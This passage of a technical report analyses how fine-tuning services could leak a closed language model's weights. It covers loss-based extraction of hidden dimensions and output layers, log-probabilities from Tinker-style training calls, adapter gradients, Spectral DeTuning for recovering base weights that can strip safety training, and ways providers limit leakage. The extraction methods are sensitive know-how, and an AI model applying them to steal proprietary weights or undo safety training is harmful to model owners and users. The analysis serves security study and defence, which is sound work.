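| Hidden dimension | 16.8 million | 16,800 | 117 days |
| Output layer | 410 million | 410,000 | 7.8 years |

These times assume that every loss is precise, describes one known example and contains no unknown part that varies with the target token. They also assume that the attacker knows the order of the losses and can keep the base model effectively unchanged during each job. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, where the same job took up to 40 minutes, finding the dimension could take about 15 months and recovering the layer 31 years.

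If 100 separate accounts each ran jobs at full speed in parallel, the time needed to collect enough losses for the output layer would fall to about 28 days. The time required is therefore not a firm barrier, although a provider would have good reason to notice 410,000 training jobs that barely changed a model.

Choosing the examples more cleverly wouldn't greatly reduce the number of losses the attacker needs. The output layer has 410 million entries, and the unknown matrix *G* accounts for only 16.8 million of them. The attacker still has to determine about 393 million independent numbers, and each loss supplies one equation.

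Extracting the same output layer through inference would have been easier before OpenAI changed its service in 2024. It would have taken about 100 million queries with the most precise method that Carlini and colleagues tested, or 1.5 billion with their best method that didn't use log-probabilities. Both figures are large, but customers can normally run many queries at once.

Google's April 2025 limits removed the access that the table is based on. Even if each job under those limits still gave one usable loss and took only one minute, running one job at a time would take 32 years to find the hidden dimension and 779 years to recover the output layer.

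A successful attack would still leave most of the model unknown. In a model with a trillion parameters, 410 million weights are 0.04% of the total. Such a large model would probably have a hidden dimension well above 4,096. At 16,384, the output layer would have 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16%, and would take 31 years to recover at the original Gemini rate. The output layer of LLaMA 7B contains about 2% of that model's weights.

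The hidden dimension could be more useful than these shares suggest. Carlini and colleagues note that it often correlates with a model's total number of parameters, which many developers keep secret. In this example, finding the hidden dimension also takes only about a twenty-fourth as many losses as recovering the output layer.

### Memorized training text

Fine-tuning can also expose some of the base model's training text. Language models memorize parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them word for word. Training chat models to answer questions helpfully usually makes them less likely to do this. But Nasr and colleagues found that a production version of ChatGPT repeated much more memorized training text after they fine-tuned it.

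Such a leak can be serious because the text may include personal information or copyrighted work. But it doesn't recover the model's parameters, because many different sets of weights could together give the recited passage a high probability. Even two models with different architectures could recite the same web page. In the three-token example, seeing the model choose "mat" suggests that "mat" has a high logit, but it doesn't reveal the row (1, 1) or the hidden state (2, 1).

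The text also comes from prompting the fine-tuned model, not from its training metrics. A loss could still help by showing how easily a model might recite a known passage. Liu and colleagues measure this risk by the average number of queries an attacker needs. They say a service protects a passage at level *b* if no attacker who sees only the service's outputs can expect to obtain the passage in fewer than 2ᵇ queries.

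For example, if a model gives each token of a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9, the total loss is 5.27. The probability of the whole passage is 0.5%, so someone sampling from the same prompt would need about 194 tries on average to produce it. This corresponds to a level of at most 7.6, since a better prompt or different settings might produce the passage sooner. The customer must already have the passage to measure its loss, so the loss can help confirm that a model can recite a text but can't reveal text the customer doesn't have.

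A low loss also doesn't prove that the text was in the training data, because some text is easy to predict anyway. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with GPT-2, which they fine-tuned on emails from the energy company Enron. The tuned model was likely to produce some short fragments of the emails even though fine-tuning had raised their probability only slightly, and unlikely to produce others even though fine-tuning had raised their probability a great deal.

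## Since October 2025: log-probabilities from low-level training calls

Job-level fine-tuning services combine many log-probabilities into one loss, which is hard to use for measuring a model. Tinker, which Thinking Machines announced as a private beta on 1 October 2025, returns the log-probabilities separately (Crouse, 2025, *Mira Murati's AI Lab Releases Its First Product*). InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* contrasts Tinker with higher-level services such as OpenAI's because customers build their own training methods from its basic operations.

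Thinking Machines describes Tinker as a service for open-weight models, so these log-probabilities don't reveal any secret base weights. But they show what customers could learn from the same calls on a closed model.

### One training step

The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor. It prepares the data and determines which call to make next. Thinking Machines' servers hold the model and run the forward and backward passes.

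To train a model on "The cat sat on the roof", the customer first converts the text into numbers that identify its tokens. According to Thinking Machines' *Loss Functions*, a training example contains the input tokens, a target for each position and a weight for each target. Here the input is "The cat sat on the", and the targets are "cat", "sat", "on", "the" and "roof". If the first four targets have a weight of 0 and the last has a weight of 1, only "roof" counts towards the loss.

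The customer then uses four main calls.

| Call | Customer sends | Server returns |
|---|---|---|
| `forward_backward` | Tokens, targets, weights and the name of a loss function | A log-probability for each target, and metrics such as the summed loss |
| `optim_step` | The learning rate and other optimizer settings | A response to the optimizer step |
| `sample` | A prompt and sampling settings | Generated tokens, with log-probabilities on request |
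| `save_state` | A name for the checkpoint | The checkpoint's storage path |

In this example, `forward_backward` returns log-probabilities for all five targets, including the four with a weight of 0. If the model gives "roof" a probability of 0.259, as in the first section, the last log-probability is −1.349 and the summed loss is 1.349.

The server updates the LoRA adapter only when the customer calls `optim_step`, which applies the gradient and leaves the base weights unchanged. The customer can then save the adapter for inference and call `sample` to see how the model now answers. `save_state` stores the adapter and the optimizer's state so training can resume. The customer can also download the adapter.

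### Where the gradients go

Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.ForwardBackwardOutput* lists three fields in the object that `forward_backward` returns, which hold the type of the output records, the records themselves and the metrics. There is no field for gradients, although the call returns "outputs, loss, and gradients" according to *TrainingClient*, Thinking Machines' reference page for the training calls.

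The loss has no separate field either, although the reference page's example code prints one. Customers find the loss among the metrics. The developers of Tinkex, an independent version of the client software for the programming language Elixir, warn users about this.

The output records could hold any named list of numbers, so the three fields alone don't rule out gradients. But for the standard loss, the documentation lists only log-probabilities in those records. The 2025 edition of Thinking Machines' *TINKER DOCUMENTATION* also states that the server has added the gradients to the model's optimizer state by the time a `forward_backward` call finishes.

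Gradient values therefore probably stay on the server, and "returns gradients" probably means only that the server has computed them. This conclusion is based on documentation and type definitions, not on a recording of what the server sends. The evidence is weaker for `optim_step`, because the reference page doesn't list the contents of its response.

### Several targets at one position

In the 2025 edition, each position had one target token, but customers can now name several. According to Thinking Machines' *Cross-Entropy*, a customer who lists *K* target tokens at each of *N* positions gets back *N* × *K* log-probabilities.

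In the three-token example, a customer could ask for the log-probabilities of "mat", "roof" and "moon" after "The cat sat on the" and receive −0.349, −1.349 and −3.349. These give the model's whole probability distribution for this position. The 2024 attack needed logit bias to measure unlikely tokens, but here the customer can request their log-probabilities directly.

The weights affect only training. A customer can give one candidate a weight of 1 and the others 0, and the server still returns a log-probability for every candidate.

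An ordinary reason for customers to want several targets is to train one model to imitate another. In Thinking Machines' example, a 235-billion-parameter model generates an answer, and a 30-billion-parameter model learns to match the larger model's probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Neither the example nor the reference page gives a maximum for *K*.

### Custom losses on the customer's computer

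Log-probabilities also have to reach customers who write their own loss functions. Tinker doesn't normally send the customer's function to the server. Thinking Machines' *Custom Loss Functions* explains how the two computers divide the work:

1. The server runs a forward pass and sends the targets' log-probabilities to the customer.
2. The customer's program computes the loss from them, then works out how fast the loss would change with each log-probability.
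3. The program sends these rates to the server as weights on the targets.
4. The server runs another forward pass and a backward pass to compute the gradient for the adapter.

For example, a customer might want the model to prefer "roof" to "mat" and not care about "moon". Counting only "mat" and "roof", their probabilities are 0.731 and 0.269, so the loss for choosing "roof" is 1.313. Raising the log-probability of "mat" increases this loss at a rate of 0.731, and raising that of "roof" decreases it at the same rate. The standard loss function includes a minus sign, so the program reverses the signs of these rates and sends weights of −0.731 for "mat" and 0.731 for "roof". The Tinkex client does the same.

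With these weights, the server's own loss is 0.731 instead of 1.313. The two losses have different values but the same gradient, so the adapter changes exactly as the customer intended.

Gradients therefore cross the network only from the customer to the server. They are gradients with respect to the log-probabilities the customer has just received, not the model's weights. A custom loss gives an attacker nothing beyond those log-probabilities, because the attacker wrote the loss function and could apply it to them at any time.

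With the extra forward pass, the server does about 1.5 times as much computation for a custom loss, which can take up to three times as long. Thinking Machines now also offers a type of custom loss that runs on the server in a single pass.

### Measuring the base model without training it

The Gemini attack needed a tiny learning rate because Google's service updated the model after every batch. On Tinker, a customer can call `forward`, which runs only the forward pass and returns the log-probabilities. Even `forward_backward` leaves the weights unchanged until the customer calls `optim_step`. A new LoRA adapter has no effect at first, so all log-probabilities returned before the first update are those of the base model.

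Low-level training calls remove several problems that Labunets and colleagues had to work around. The server returns one record per example, so the attacker doesn't have to discover a hidden order. The customer's own code turns a conversation into tokens and adds any formatting markers, so no hidden tokens enter the loss. There is no equivalent of the unknown term *K*(*X*) in Gemini's loss, because each log-probability belongs to a known token at a known position.

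Google's April 2025 fix wouldn't protect a closed model behind these calls. A minimum learning rate has no effect if the customer never updates the model, and a larger minimum batch size doesn't hide values that the server returns separately.

Even if a provider returned only the summed loss, customers could recover the log-probability of a single target. If they gave that target a weight of 1 and all the others 0, the sum would be its negative log-probability. Running custom losses on the server might not hide these values either. A loss function that runs on the customer's computer can also return metrics of the customer's choice, and if one on the server could do the same, the customer could have it return a log-probability. To hide these values, a provider would have to restrict both the target weights and the loss functions that customers can use, which would remove much of the control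 that a low-level service offers.

### Comparison with inference and fine-tuning jobs

On Tinker, the log-probabilities from training calls reveal nothing that a customer can't already get from inference. According to Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient*, the inference service can return the log-probability of every token in a prompt, and of any tokens the customer names at any position. A customer can request these values from the base model without opening a training session.

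The comparison would differ for a closed model with restricted inference. For such a model, the table compares Tinker-style calls with a job-level fine-tuning service and with inference that returns only the 20 most likely tokens.

| | Low-level training call | Fine-tuning job | Inference with top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Any token the customer names | Chosen targets, combined into a loss | Tokens the model ranks highest |
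| Precision | A separate value for each token | A sum or average, sometimes with hidden tokens | A separate value for each token |
| Number, for eight 50-token answers | 400, or 8,000 with 20 targets per position | One per training step | 8,000 |
| Cost in time | About 10 seconds per call on Tinker in 2025 | Minutes or hours per job | Usually seconds per query |

The methods in the first and last columns can each supply 8,000 log-probabilities for the same eight answers, but the training call lets the customer pick the tokens. This matters because the output-layer attack compares the logits of the same tokens after many different prompts, and the 20 most likely tokens change from prompt to prompt. Low-level calls would therefore restore the control over tokens that customers lost in 2024, when OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities.

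The low-level call is better than a fine-tuning job on every test. The 2025 documentation describes training in cycles of about 10 seconds. With one call of 8,000 values per cycle, an attacker could collect the 16.8 million values needed for a hidden dimension of 4,096 in about six hours, compared with 117 days from Gemini's losses. The 410 million values for the output layer would take about six days instead of 7.8 years. To match these times, a closed service would have to run at Tinker's speed and accept such calls without limits.

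Thinking Machines' *tinker.types.SampleResponse* describes the log-probabilities of prompt tokens as 32-bit numbers, but their last digits may not be reliable. According to the 2025 documentation, the training and inference systems compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights, partly because of rounding. An attacker who combined values from both systems would have to treat these differences as noise.

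### Expert statistics

For some models, `forward_backward` also returns figures that Thinking Machines doesn't list for inference. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many smaller networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. One of these figures is the share of experts that received at least one token, averaged across layers. Developers use this share to notice when a model has stopped using some of its experts.

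On a closed model, this figure could reveal what fraction of its experts the model uses for each token, but not how many experts it has. For example, if each layer sends a token to 8 of its 128 experts, a training example with a single token would give a share of 8/128, or 0.0625. This assumes that all the layers have the same design and that the service counts only the customer's tokens.

With two tokens, the share of experts used would be 0.0625 if both tokens went to the same experts in every layer and 0.125 if they never shared one. That share would depend on the weights that assign tokens to experts. But because it is averaged over all layers, it wouldn't show which experts were used in any one layer, and a single value would reveal very little about any particular weight.

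### Comparable services

Several other companies offer similar calls, and Fireworks AI's can return more than Tinker's. The company's *Loss Functions* describes a training service that works with Tinker's data types and sends the customer a log-probability for each token. Customers can also request "pooled hidden states", which are either the average of a text's hidden states or only the last one, and use them in a custom loss function on their own computer.

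On a closed model, hidden states would reveal far more than log-probabilities. A hidden state is a list of numbers whose length is normally the hidden dimension, so an attacker could learn that dimension from one call. If the hidden state were also the exact input to the output layer, the attacker could avoid the unknown matrix *G* that limited the 2024 attack.

We can see this in the three-token model. With the hidden state (2, 1), the log-probability of "mat" is 1 higher than that of "roof". With (0, 1), the two are equal. Only (0.5, 0) gives 1 when multiplied by (2, 1) and 0 when multiplied by (0, 1). This is the "mat" row of the output layer, (1, 1), minus the "roof" row, (0.5, 1).

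The attacker could recover the difference between any two rows this way. The only unknown would be a single list of numbers added to every row, which shifts all the logits equally and so doesn't change any probability. The attacker would still need log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary, for at least as many prompts as the model has hidden dimensions. Fireworks AI doesn't specify which layer the hidden states come from or whether the service rescales them, so it is unclear whether the calculation would work there without further steps.

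Baseten's Loops service supports `forward_backward`, custom losses and one or several targets per position. Its documentation mentions GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Together AI's *API Reference* covers xorl, a training server that accepts some of the same requests as Tinker. Xorl has a separate forward call for log-probabilities and can train either a LoRA adapter or all of a model's weights. A company could in principle load a closed model into such a server and sell access to it.

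The documentation for these calls doesn't mention a base model that any of the four companies intends to keep closed. The closed-model cases above are therefore hypothetical, and their calculations are not results from actual attacks.

Thinking Machines also trains its own models and released the first, Inkling, in July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the full weights are public and customers can fine-tune the model on Tinker. Axios adds that the company's later models won't necessarily be open.

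Tinker may already have briefly offered a model with unpublished weights. An undated launch listing on hunted.space describes Inkling 2 Small, a newer model with 594 billion parameters, as available for fine-tuning on Tinker, with the full weights "coming soon". If the listing is accurate, customers could use these calls on a model whose weights they couldn't yet download. Anything they learned about the weights would have stopped being secret once Thinking Machines released them.

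## What gradients and trained adapters would add

A service that returned gradients and trained adapters might reveal weights that log-probabilities don't, because gradients and adapters are computed inside the model, while log-probabilities describe only its output. How much a customer sees depends on where the service sends the gradients.

| Case | What the customer receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
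| Gradients stay on the server | Losses or log-probabilities, before and after training steps | OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs |
| The service returns gradients | Every entry of the gradients for *A* and *B*, at every step | None of the services described so far clearly does this |
| The service returns only the trained adapter | The final *A* and *B*, or those of saved checkpoints | Tinker, for open-weight models |

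In the first case, the customer can see only the effects of a gradient, such as a drop in the loss. In the other two, the customer gets numbers from individual layers.

### The gradients of *A* and *B*

A layer with a LoRA adapter computes

*y* = *Wx* + *BAx*,

where *W* is frozen. As before, *e* is the error vector for *y*, and a matrix's gradient is the error times its input. The input to *B* is *Ax*, so its gradient is

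∂*L*/∂*B* = *e* (*Ax*)ᵀ.

The input to *A* is *x*, but its output still has to pass through *B* before it reaches *y*. The error at that point is therefore *B*ᵀ*e*, and the gradient for *A* is

∂*L*/∂*A* = (*B*ᵀ*e*) *x*ᵀ.

Hu and colleagues also multiply *BAx* by a constant, which multiplies both gradients by the same amount.

The formula for *A* explains why the first update changes only *B*. While *B* is still all zeros, *B*ᵀ*e* is zero too.

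For example, suppose the three-token model has a rank-1 adapter on its output layer. The hidden state *x* is (2, 1), the target is "roof", and *A* starts as (1, 0), so *Ax* is 2. The errors for "mat", "roof" and "moon" are 0.705, −0.741 and 0.035, so the gradient for *B* is about (1.41, −1.48, 0.07). With the simplest optimizer and a learning rate of 0.1, *B* becomes (−0.141, 0.148, −0.007).

If the second step uses the same example, the errors are now 0.581, −0.619 and 0.038, and *B*ᵀ*e* is −0.174. The gradient for *A* is −0.174 times (2, 1), or about (−0.35, −0.17). From this step on, *A* changes too, and its gradient is a multiple of the hidden state.

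### Why this isn't *W*

For a single token, the gradient for *B* contains the error *e* up to scale, and from the second step the gradient for *A* normally contains the input *x* up to scale. A customer can't get either through inference for a layer deep inside a closed model. The input depends on the weights of all the earlier layers, and the error depends on those of the later layers and also on *W*, because the loss depends on *Wx*. A customer who received these gradients would therefore see a good deal of the model's internal computation.

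The customer still wouldn't see *W*, because many different matrices give the same gradients. Suppose the "mat" row of the output layer were (2, −1) instead of (1, 1). For the hidden state (2, 1), the logit would still be 3, so the errors and both gradients would stay the same. For the hidden state (0, 1), the logit would be −1 instead of 1, so an example with that state could distinguish the two rows. The gradients from each example therefore depend on *W* only through what it does to one input.

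In a middle layer, the gradients don't contain *Wx* either. They contain *x* and *e*, and *Wx* affects them only after later layers have processed it. The scales of *x* and *e* are also unknown, since doubling *x* and halving *e* leaves both gradients unchanged.

The gradients contain some indirect information about *W*. To continue the backward pass, the server computes the error for the layer's input, (*W* + *BA*)ᵀ*e*, and uses it to work out the gradients of earlier layers. The errors in neighbouring layers are therefore related through the weights between them, along with any attention, normalization and nonlinear functions. Gradients from many layers and examples would rule out many possible values of *W*. It is an open question whether anyone could solve these relations for the weights of a large model.

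Work on split federated learning gives some reason to doubt that adapter gradients would reveal the weights. Li and colleagues had input gradients, which depend on the weights more directly than adapter gradients do, and still produced only functional copies of the model.

The output layer is a special case because a customer with log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary can already calculate the errors. The gradients would add the hidden state, which would remove most of the ambiguity in the 2024 attack, as Fireworks AI's hidden states might. This applies only if the service trains an adapter on the output layer, and Hu and colleagues trained adapters only on attention matrices.

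### From one gradient to a trained adapter

Several things make even this internal information harder to read. Some of them already affect a single gradient, and others only the trained adapter.

The adapter's low rank limits how much of the input reaches *B*. In a layer that is 4,096 wide, *x* has 4,096 entries, but *Ax* has only four at rank 4. For a single token, the gradient for *A* still contains the whole direction of *x*. The low rank matters more when the service adds up the gradients of many tokens.

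*MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) writes a linear layer's gradient as one matrix product that sums over all the tokens. For an adapter matrix, the rank of this sum can't exceed the number of tokens or the adapter's rank *r*, which the paper says is typically between 1 and 64. *DAGER* (2024) uses the low-rank structure of such gradients in attention layers to reconstruct training text. According to *MineGrad*, that method works on LoRA only if the batch has no more tokens than *r*. With more tokens, the gradient has too few independent directions to show which inputs produced it.

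A batch of eight 50-token answers has at least 400 tokens. Setting a target's loss weight to zero doesn't necessarily remove its position from the sum, because attention lets later tokens use information from earlier positions in a middle layer, and those positions still affect the loss.

If the customer receives only the adapter, the optimizer hides more. Many services use a version of Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, give its formula. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, *m*, and another of the squared gradient, *v*. After correcting both for having started at zero, it changes the weight by

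−learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + *ε*),

where *ε* is a tiny constant. In the first step, *m* is the gradient *g* and *v* is *g*². The fraction is then almost exactly 1 or −1, so the change reveals the gradient's sign but not its size.

| Entry of *B* | Gradient if *A* = (1, 0) | Gradient if *A* = (0, 1) | First Adam update, learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1.41 | 0.71 | −0.1 |
| roof | −1.48 | −0.74 | 0.1 |
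| moon | 0.07 | 0.04 | −0.1 |

The "moon" entry moves as far as the "roof" entry, although its gradient is about 20 times smaller. The update is also the same for both starting values of *A*, even though one gives a gradient twice as large. At rank 4, a single token's first update to a *B* with 4,096 rows changes 16,384 entries, but these have only 4,099 independent signs because each entry's sign is the product of one sign from *e* and one from *Ax*. In later steps, an update's size depends on how a weight's gradient compares with its own earlier gradients, so the gradient's absolute size is still mostly lost.

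Rounding removes further detail. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, has only 128 values from 1 up to 2, so 1.411 becomes 1.414. This has little effect on the direction of a large gradient, but it can erase small differences between two gradients.

The number of steps matters more. Each step adds an update based on different data, and *A*, *B* and the errors change between steps. A job with 100 steps of 400 tokens each combines 40,000 inputs and 40,000 errors. At rank 4, the adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 layer has 32,768 numbers, fewer than one per input. Separate gradients for every step would preserve much more of this information than the finished adapter.

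### What a trained adapter contains

An adapter describes a change to *W*, and the same change could be added to any matrix of the same shape. If an adapter adds (0.2, 0) to the "mat" row, the row could have gone from (1, 1) to (1.2, 1) or from (5, −3) to (5.2, −3).

Training fitted that change to the base model, so the adapter may still contain some information about *W*. Hu and colleagues measured this connection for a rank-4 adapter in the 48th layer of GPT-3. They compared the adapter with the attention matrix it modified, measuring size by the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

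| Part of the GPT-3 matrix | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|
| Whole matrix | 61.95 |
| Part in the matrix's own four strongest directions | 21.67 |
| Part in the adapter's four directions | 0.32 |
| Part in four random directions | 0.02 |

The adapter's directions contain 16 times as much of *W* as random directions do, so the adapter isn't independent of *W*. But they account for only about 0.003% of *W*'s squared norm. Hu and colleagues concluded that the adapter mostly strengthens features that are present in *W* but not prominent. A customer could learn from the adapter which directions training had strengthened, but couldn't calculate the value of 0.32, because that requires *W* itself.

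Adapters reveal more about their training data. *W2T* (2026) finds that an adapter's weights contain information about what it was trained on and how accurate it will be. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) uses adapters for image generators to estimate how many images each adapter was trained on. These findings could matter to someone who publishes an adapter, but a fine-tuning customer already has the training data.

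Collecting more adapters doesn't reveal the missing matrix *W*, even if they cover every direction of a layer, because they describe only changes to *W*. *Accurate and Efficient Low-Rank Model Merging in Core Space* (Panariello, Marczak and colleagues, 2025) shows that *T* adapters of rank *r* can be represented without loss in at most *T* × *r* directions. Twelve adapters of rank 64 could therefore cover up to 768 directions of a 4,096-wide layer, and a customer with enough adapters could cover all 4,096.

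### Recovering a base model from merged versions

A provider can also add the adapter to the base matrix and distribute the merged matrix, *W* + *BA*. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) showed that several merged versions of the same model can reveal *W* almost exactly. The researchers were concerned about developers who publish versions with safety training and assume that nobody can recover the original.

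The idea is easiest to see if each version changes only one row of the three-token model's output layer.

| Token | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1.2, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| roof | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.3) | (0.5, 1) |
| moon | (1, −2) | (1, −2) | (0.9, −2.2) |

For each row, two of the three versions agree, so the original rows must be (1, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, −2). With only the first two versions, nobody could tell which "mat" row was the original. Real adapters change every row, but only along a few directions, so the method has to look for agreement between directions instead of rows.

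Horwitz and colleagues call their method Spectral DeTuning. It begins with the average of the merged matrices as its estimate of *W*, then repeats two steps:

1. It subtracts the estimate from each merged matrix and keeps only the strongest *r* directions of the difference, using singular value decomposition. This gives an estimate of each version's *BA*.
2. It subtracts these estimates from the merged matrices and averages the results to get a better estimate of *W*.

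The method works on each layer separately, without training data and without running the model. It converges better if it starts with one direction and gradually allows more. The researchers could also infer unknown adapter ranks by comparing versions, because the difference between two merged matrices has a rank no higher than the sum of their adapters' ranks.

The researchers tested the method on three models with public weights: ViT, a transformer that classifies images; Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images; and Mistral-7B, a transformer language model. They tested it on Mistral-7B both after ordinary fine-tuning on conversations and after further training on preferences between answers.

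| Model | Merged versions | Adapter rank | W-Error of a single version | W-Error after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 16 | −4.6 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 32 | −6.9 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, conversations | 12 | 64 | −8.7 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, preferences | 8 | 64 | −9.9 | −22.1 |

W-Error is the base-10 logarithm of the mean squared error, averaged over the layers. A value of −16 means that a recovered weight is typically off by about one hundred-millionth. Averaging logarithms keeps a few badly recovered layers from dominating the figure, but it also makes them harder to notice. The recovered models behaved very much like the originals. For example, images from the recovered Stable Diffusion differed from the original model's by 0.009 on a standard measure of visual difference, compared with 0.514 for images from a single fine-tuned version.

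Higher ranks make recovery harder. In one set of tests with five versions of ViT, the W-Error was −15.6 at rank 8 but only −4.8 at rank 32. The rank-32 result is hardly better than simply using a fine-tuned version. Horwitz and colleagues didn't extend the method to models whose weights had all been fine-tuned, which they expected to be the hardest case.

These results don't carry over to a service that returns only adapter files. Spectral DeTuning needs the full merged matrices, because it estimates each *BA* and subtracts it from the merged matrix. An adapter file contains *BA* but not the merged matrix. Someone who had both could subtract one from the other to get *W* directly, without using Spectral DeTuning.

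Horwitz and colleagues state that they always mean merged weights and that their attacker has no access to the separate *A* and *B*. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* summarizes their result as recovering the original weights from "multiple LoRAs", which could suggest that adapter files are enough.

A provider that wants to keep its base model secret would also lose most of that secrecy by releasing even one merged version. Before any recovery, the weights of one Mistral-7B version tuned on conversations typically differed from the base model's by about 0.00005 (a W-Error of −8.7). Spectral DeTuning removes this small difference. Removing it matters for undoing safety training, but much less for someone who only wants a copy of an expensive model.

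### Later work

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) follows up on Spectral DeTuning with a defence for models that run on customers' devices. The defence moves the strongest few directions from each base matrix into the authorized adapters. The adapted model then works exactly as before, but the base model is nearly useless without an adapter. Its perplexity on a standard text collection rose by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3.

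When they ran Spectral DeTuning on merged versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 protected in this way, its estimates stayed far from the original weights. Adapters normally contain only changes to the weights, but this defence deliberately puts part of *W* in them, so Ahn and colleagues encrypt them. A closed provider that returned such adapters unencrypted would reveal some of its base weights.

Most research on adapter gradients, such as *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (2026), has dealt with gradient inversion, which recovers data instead of weights. Sami and colleagues go further by letting a malicious server design both the base model and the adapters. The server makes the early layers pass the text's token vectors through almost unchanged, so that separate parts of the adapter's gradient reveal separate tokens. This confirms that adapter gradients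 can contain a layer's inputs in a readable form. However, the attacker must control every weight, including the base weights, which a fine-tuning customer does not control.

Xie and colleagues study a public base model with a secret adapter. In their attack, the owner of the training data sees some of the adapted model's internal results and trains a new adapter to reproduce them. On RoBERTa-large, a transformer for classifying text, hidden states from one batch of 32 examples were enough to train a copy that matched the adapted model's answers on 99.2% of test inputs. When the attacker used only logits and added public sentences as extra queries, the copy matched on about 94%.

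The second figure is less impressive than it looks. On the three easier of Xie and colleagues' four tasks, a model that the data owner trained without access to the secret adapter already agreed with it on up to 92.2% of inputs. The copies also reproduce the adapter's behaviour, but Xie and colleagues didn't test whether their weights matched. Most importantly, the attacker knew every base weight and had to fit only a small adapter, while a customer who has the adapter and wants the base model has far more weights to recover.

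No published work appears to have recovered a transformer's hidden base weights from ordinary adapter files or adapter gradients. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* ranks parameter recovery among the most technically challenging kinds of extraction, and focuses mainly on models on devices that an attacker can physically reach. The closest result for layers below the output is Hasan and Vassilev's work on small image transformers, which relied on direct control of a layer's inputs. Neither an adapter nor its gradients would give a customer that control.

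## 2025 and 2026: how providers narrowed access, and how leakage compares with copying

What a customer can learn from fine-tuning also depends on which providers still sell it. In 2025 Google and OpenAI restricted the training settings that customers could choose. Google did so in response to the Gemini attack. In 2026 OpenAI began to close its fine-tuning service.

### OpenAI closes its service

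On 7 May 2026, OpenAI told developers that it would end self-serve fine-tuning in stages. That day it stopped accepting jobs from organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it shut out organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job.

Customers can keep using their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, and 14 January 2027 for those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions. If a customer trains one of these later models in the first week of January 2027, it will work for less than two weeks.

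OpenAI's fine-tuning service had already fallen behind its newest models. In a May 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer wrote that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement fine-tuning only for o4-mini. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the model customers could still measure through supervised fine-tuning was more than a year old.

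Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision. The company wrote that it saw fewer uses that required fine-tuning, because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and prompting had become cheaper and faster. Two customers suspected other motives, without offering evidence. One guessed in the forum thread that OpenAI was short of computing power, and another guessed in *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* that it wanted to save money.

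OpenAI's notices and the quoted email don't mention leaked weights. Microsoft also continued to fine-tune OpenAI's models and report a loss for every step, which makes leakage an unlikely reason for the decision.

### Fine-tuning at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

| Provider | Closed models | Who can start a job | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Organizations that have fine-tuned before and recently used a tuned model | November 2026 |
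| Microsoft | GPT-5, by reinforcement fine-tuning only | Customers that Microsoft approves | May 2026 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | Customers who were already fine-tuning them by 31 March 2026 | February 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | Cloud customers | July 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude | Cloud customers | May 2026 |

In February 2026, Microsoft expected to be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from April. It planned to accept new training jobs until at least the end of September and to keep the resulting models running until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI's own shutdown. It planned to allow fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini until the base models retire.

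At the end of May, Microsoft (2026) moved reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 from a preview to general availability, but customers still need approval. GPT-5 is the most recent OpenAI model in the table, though the loss from reinforcement fine-tuning doesn't give the probability of a text the customer chooses.

According to Sawers, Google still offered fine-tuning of Gemini in May, and Amazon still offered it for Claude. Google's documentation covered Gemini 3.5 Flash in July. Both companies may have changed their terms since then. Such changes can come without warning, as when OpenAI closed its service to new customers with no advance notice.

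### Ways to return less

A provider that keeps selling fine-tuning can still limit what it reveals. One option is to average the loss over more examples. This reduces the number of values reported, but the customer supplies every example and can recover the individual losses. In the three-token model, "roof" has a loss of 1.349 and "mat" a loss of 0.349, so a batch with both gives 0.849. A customer who has already measured "mat" can double 0.849 and subtract 0.349 to get the loss for "roof". An even easier method is to fill the batch with copies of one example, so that the average equals that example's loss.

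The provider could also report only one loss value per epoch, instead of as many as 1,000 for a job with 1,000 examples. But honest customers whose loss was rising because the learning rate was too high would then find out only at the end of the epoch.

Rounding the reported losses hurts honest customers less. Few would make a different decision if OpenAI reported its sample loss of 0.134 as 0.13. But rounding would hardly have hindered the Gemini attack, which only required ranking texts. The losses in the "quick brown fox" example are more than 15 apart, so they would have stayed in order even if rounded to whole numbers.

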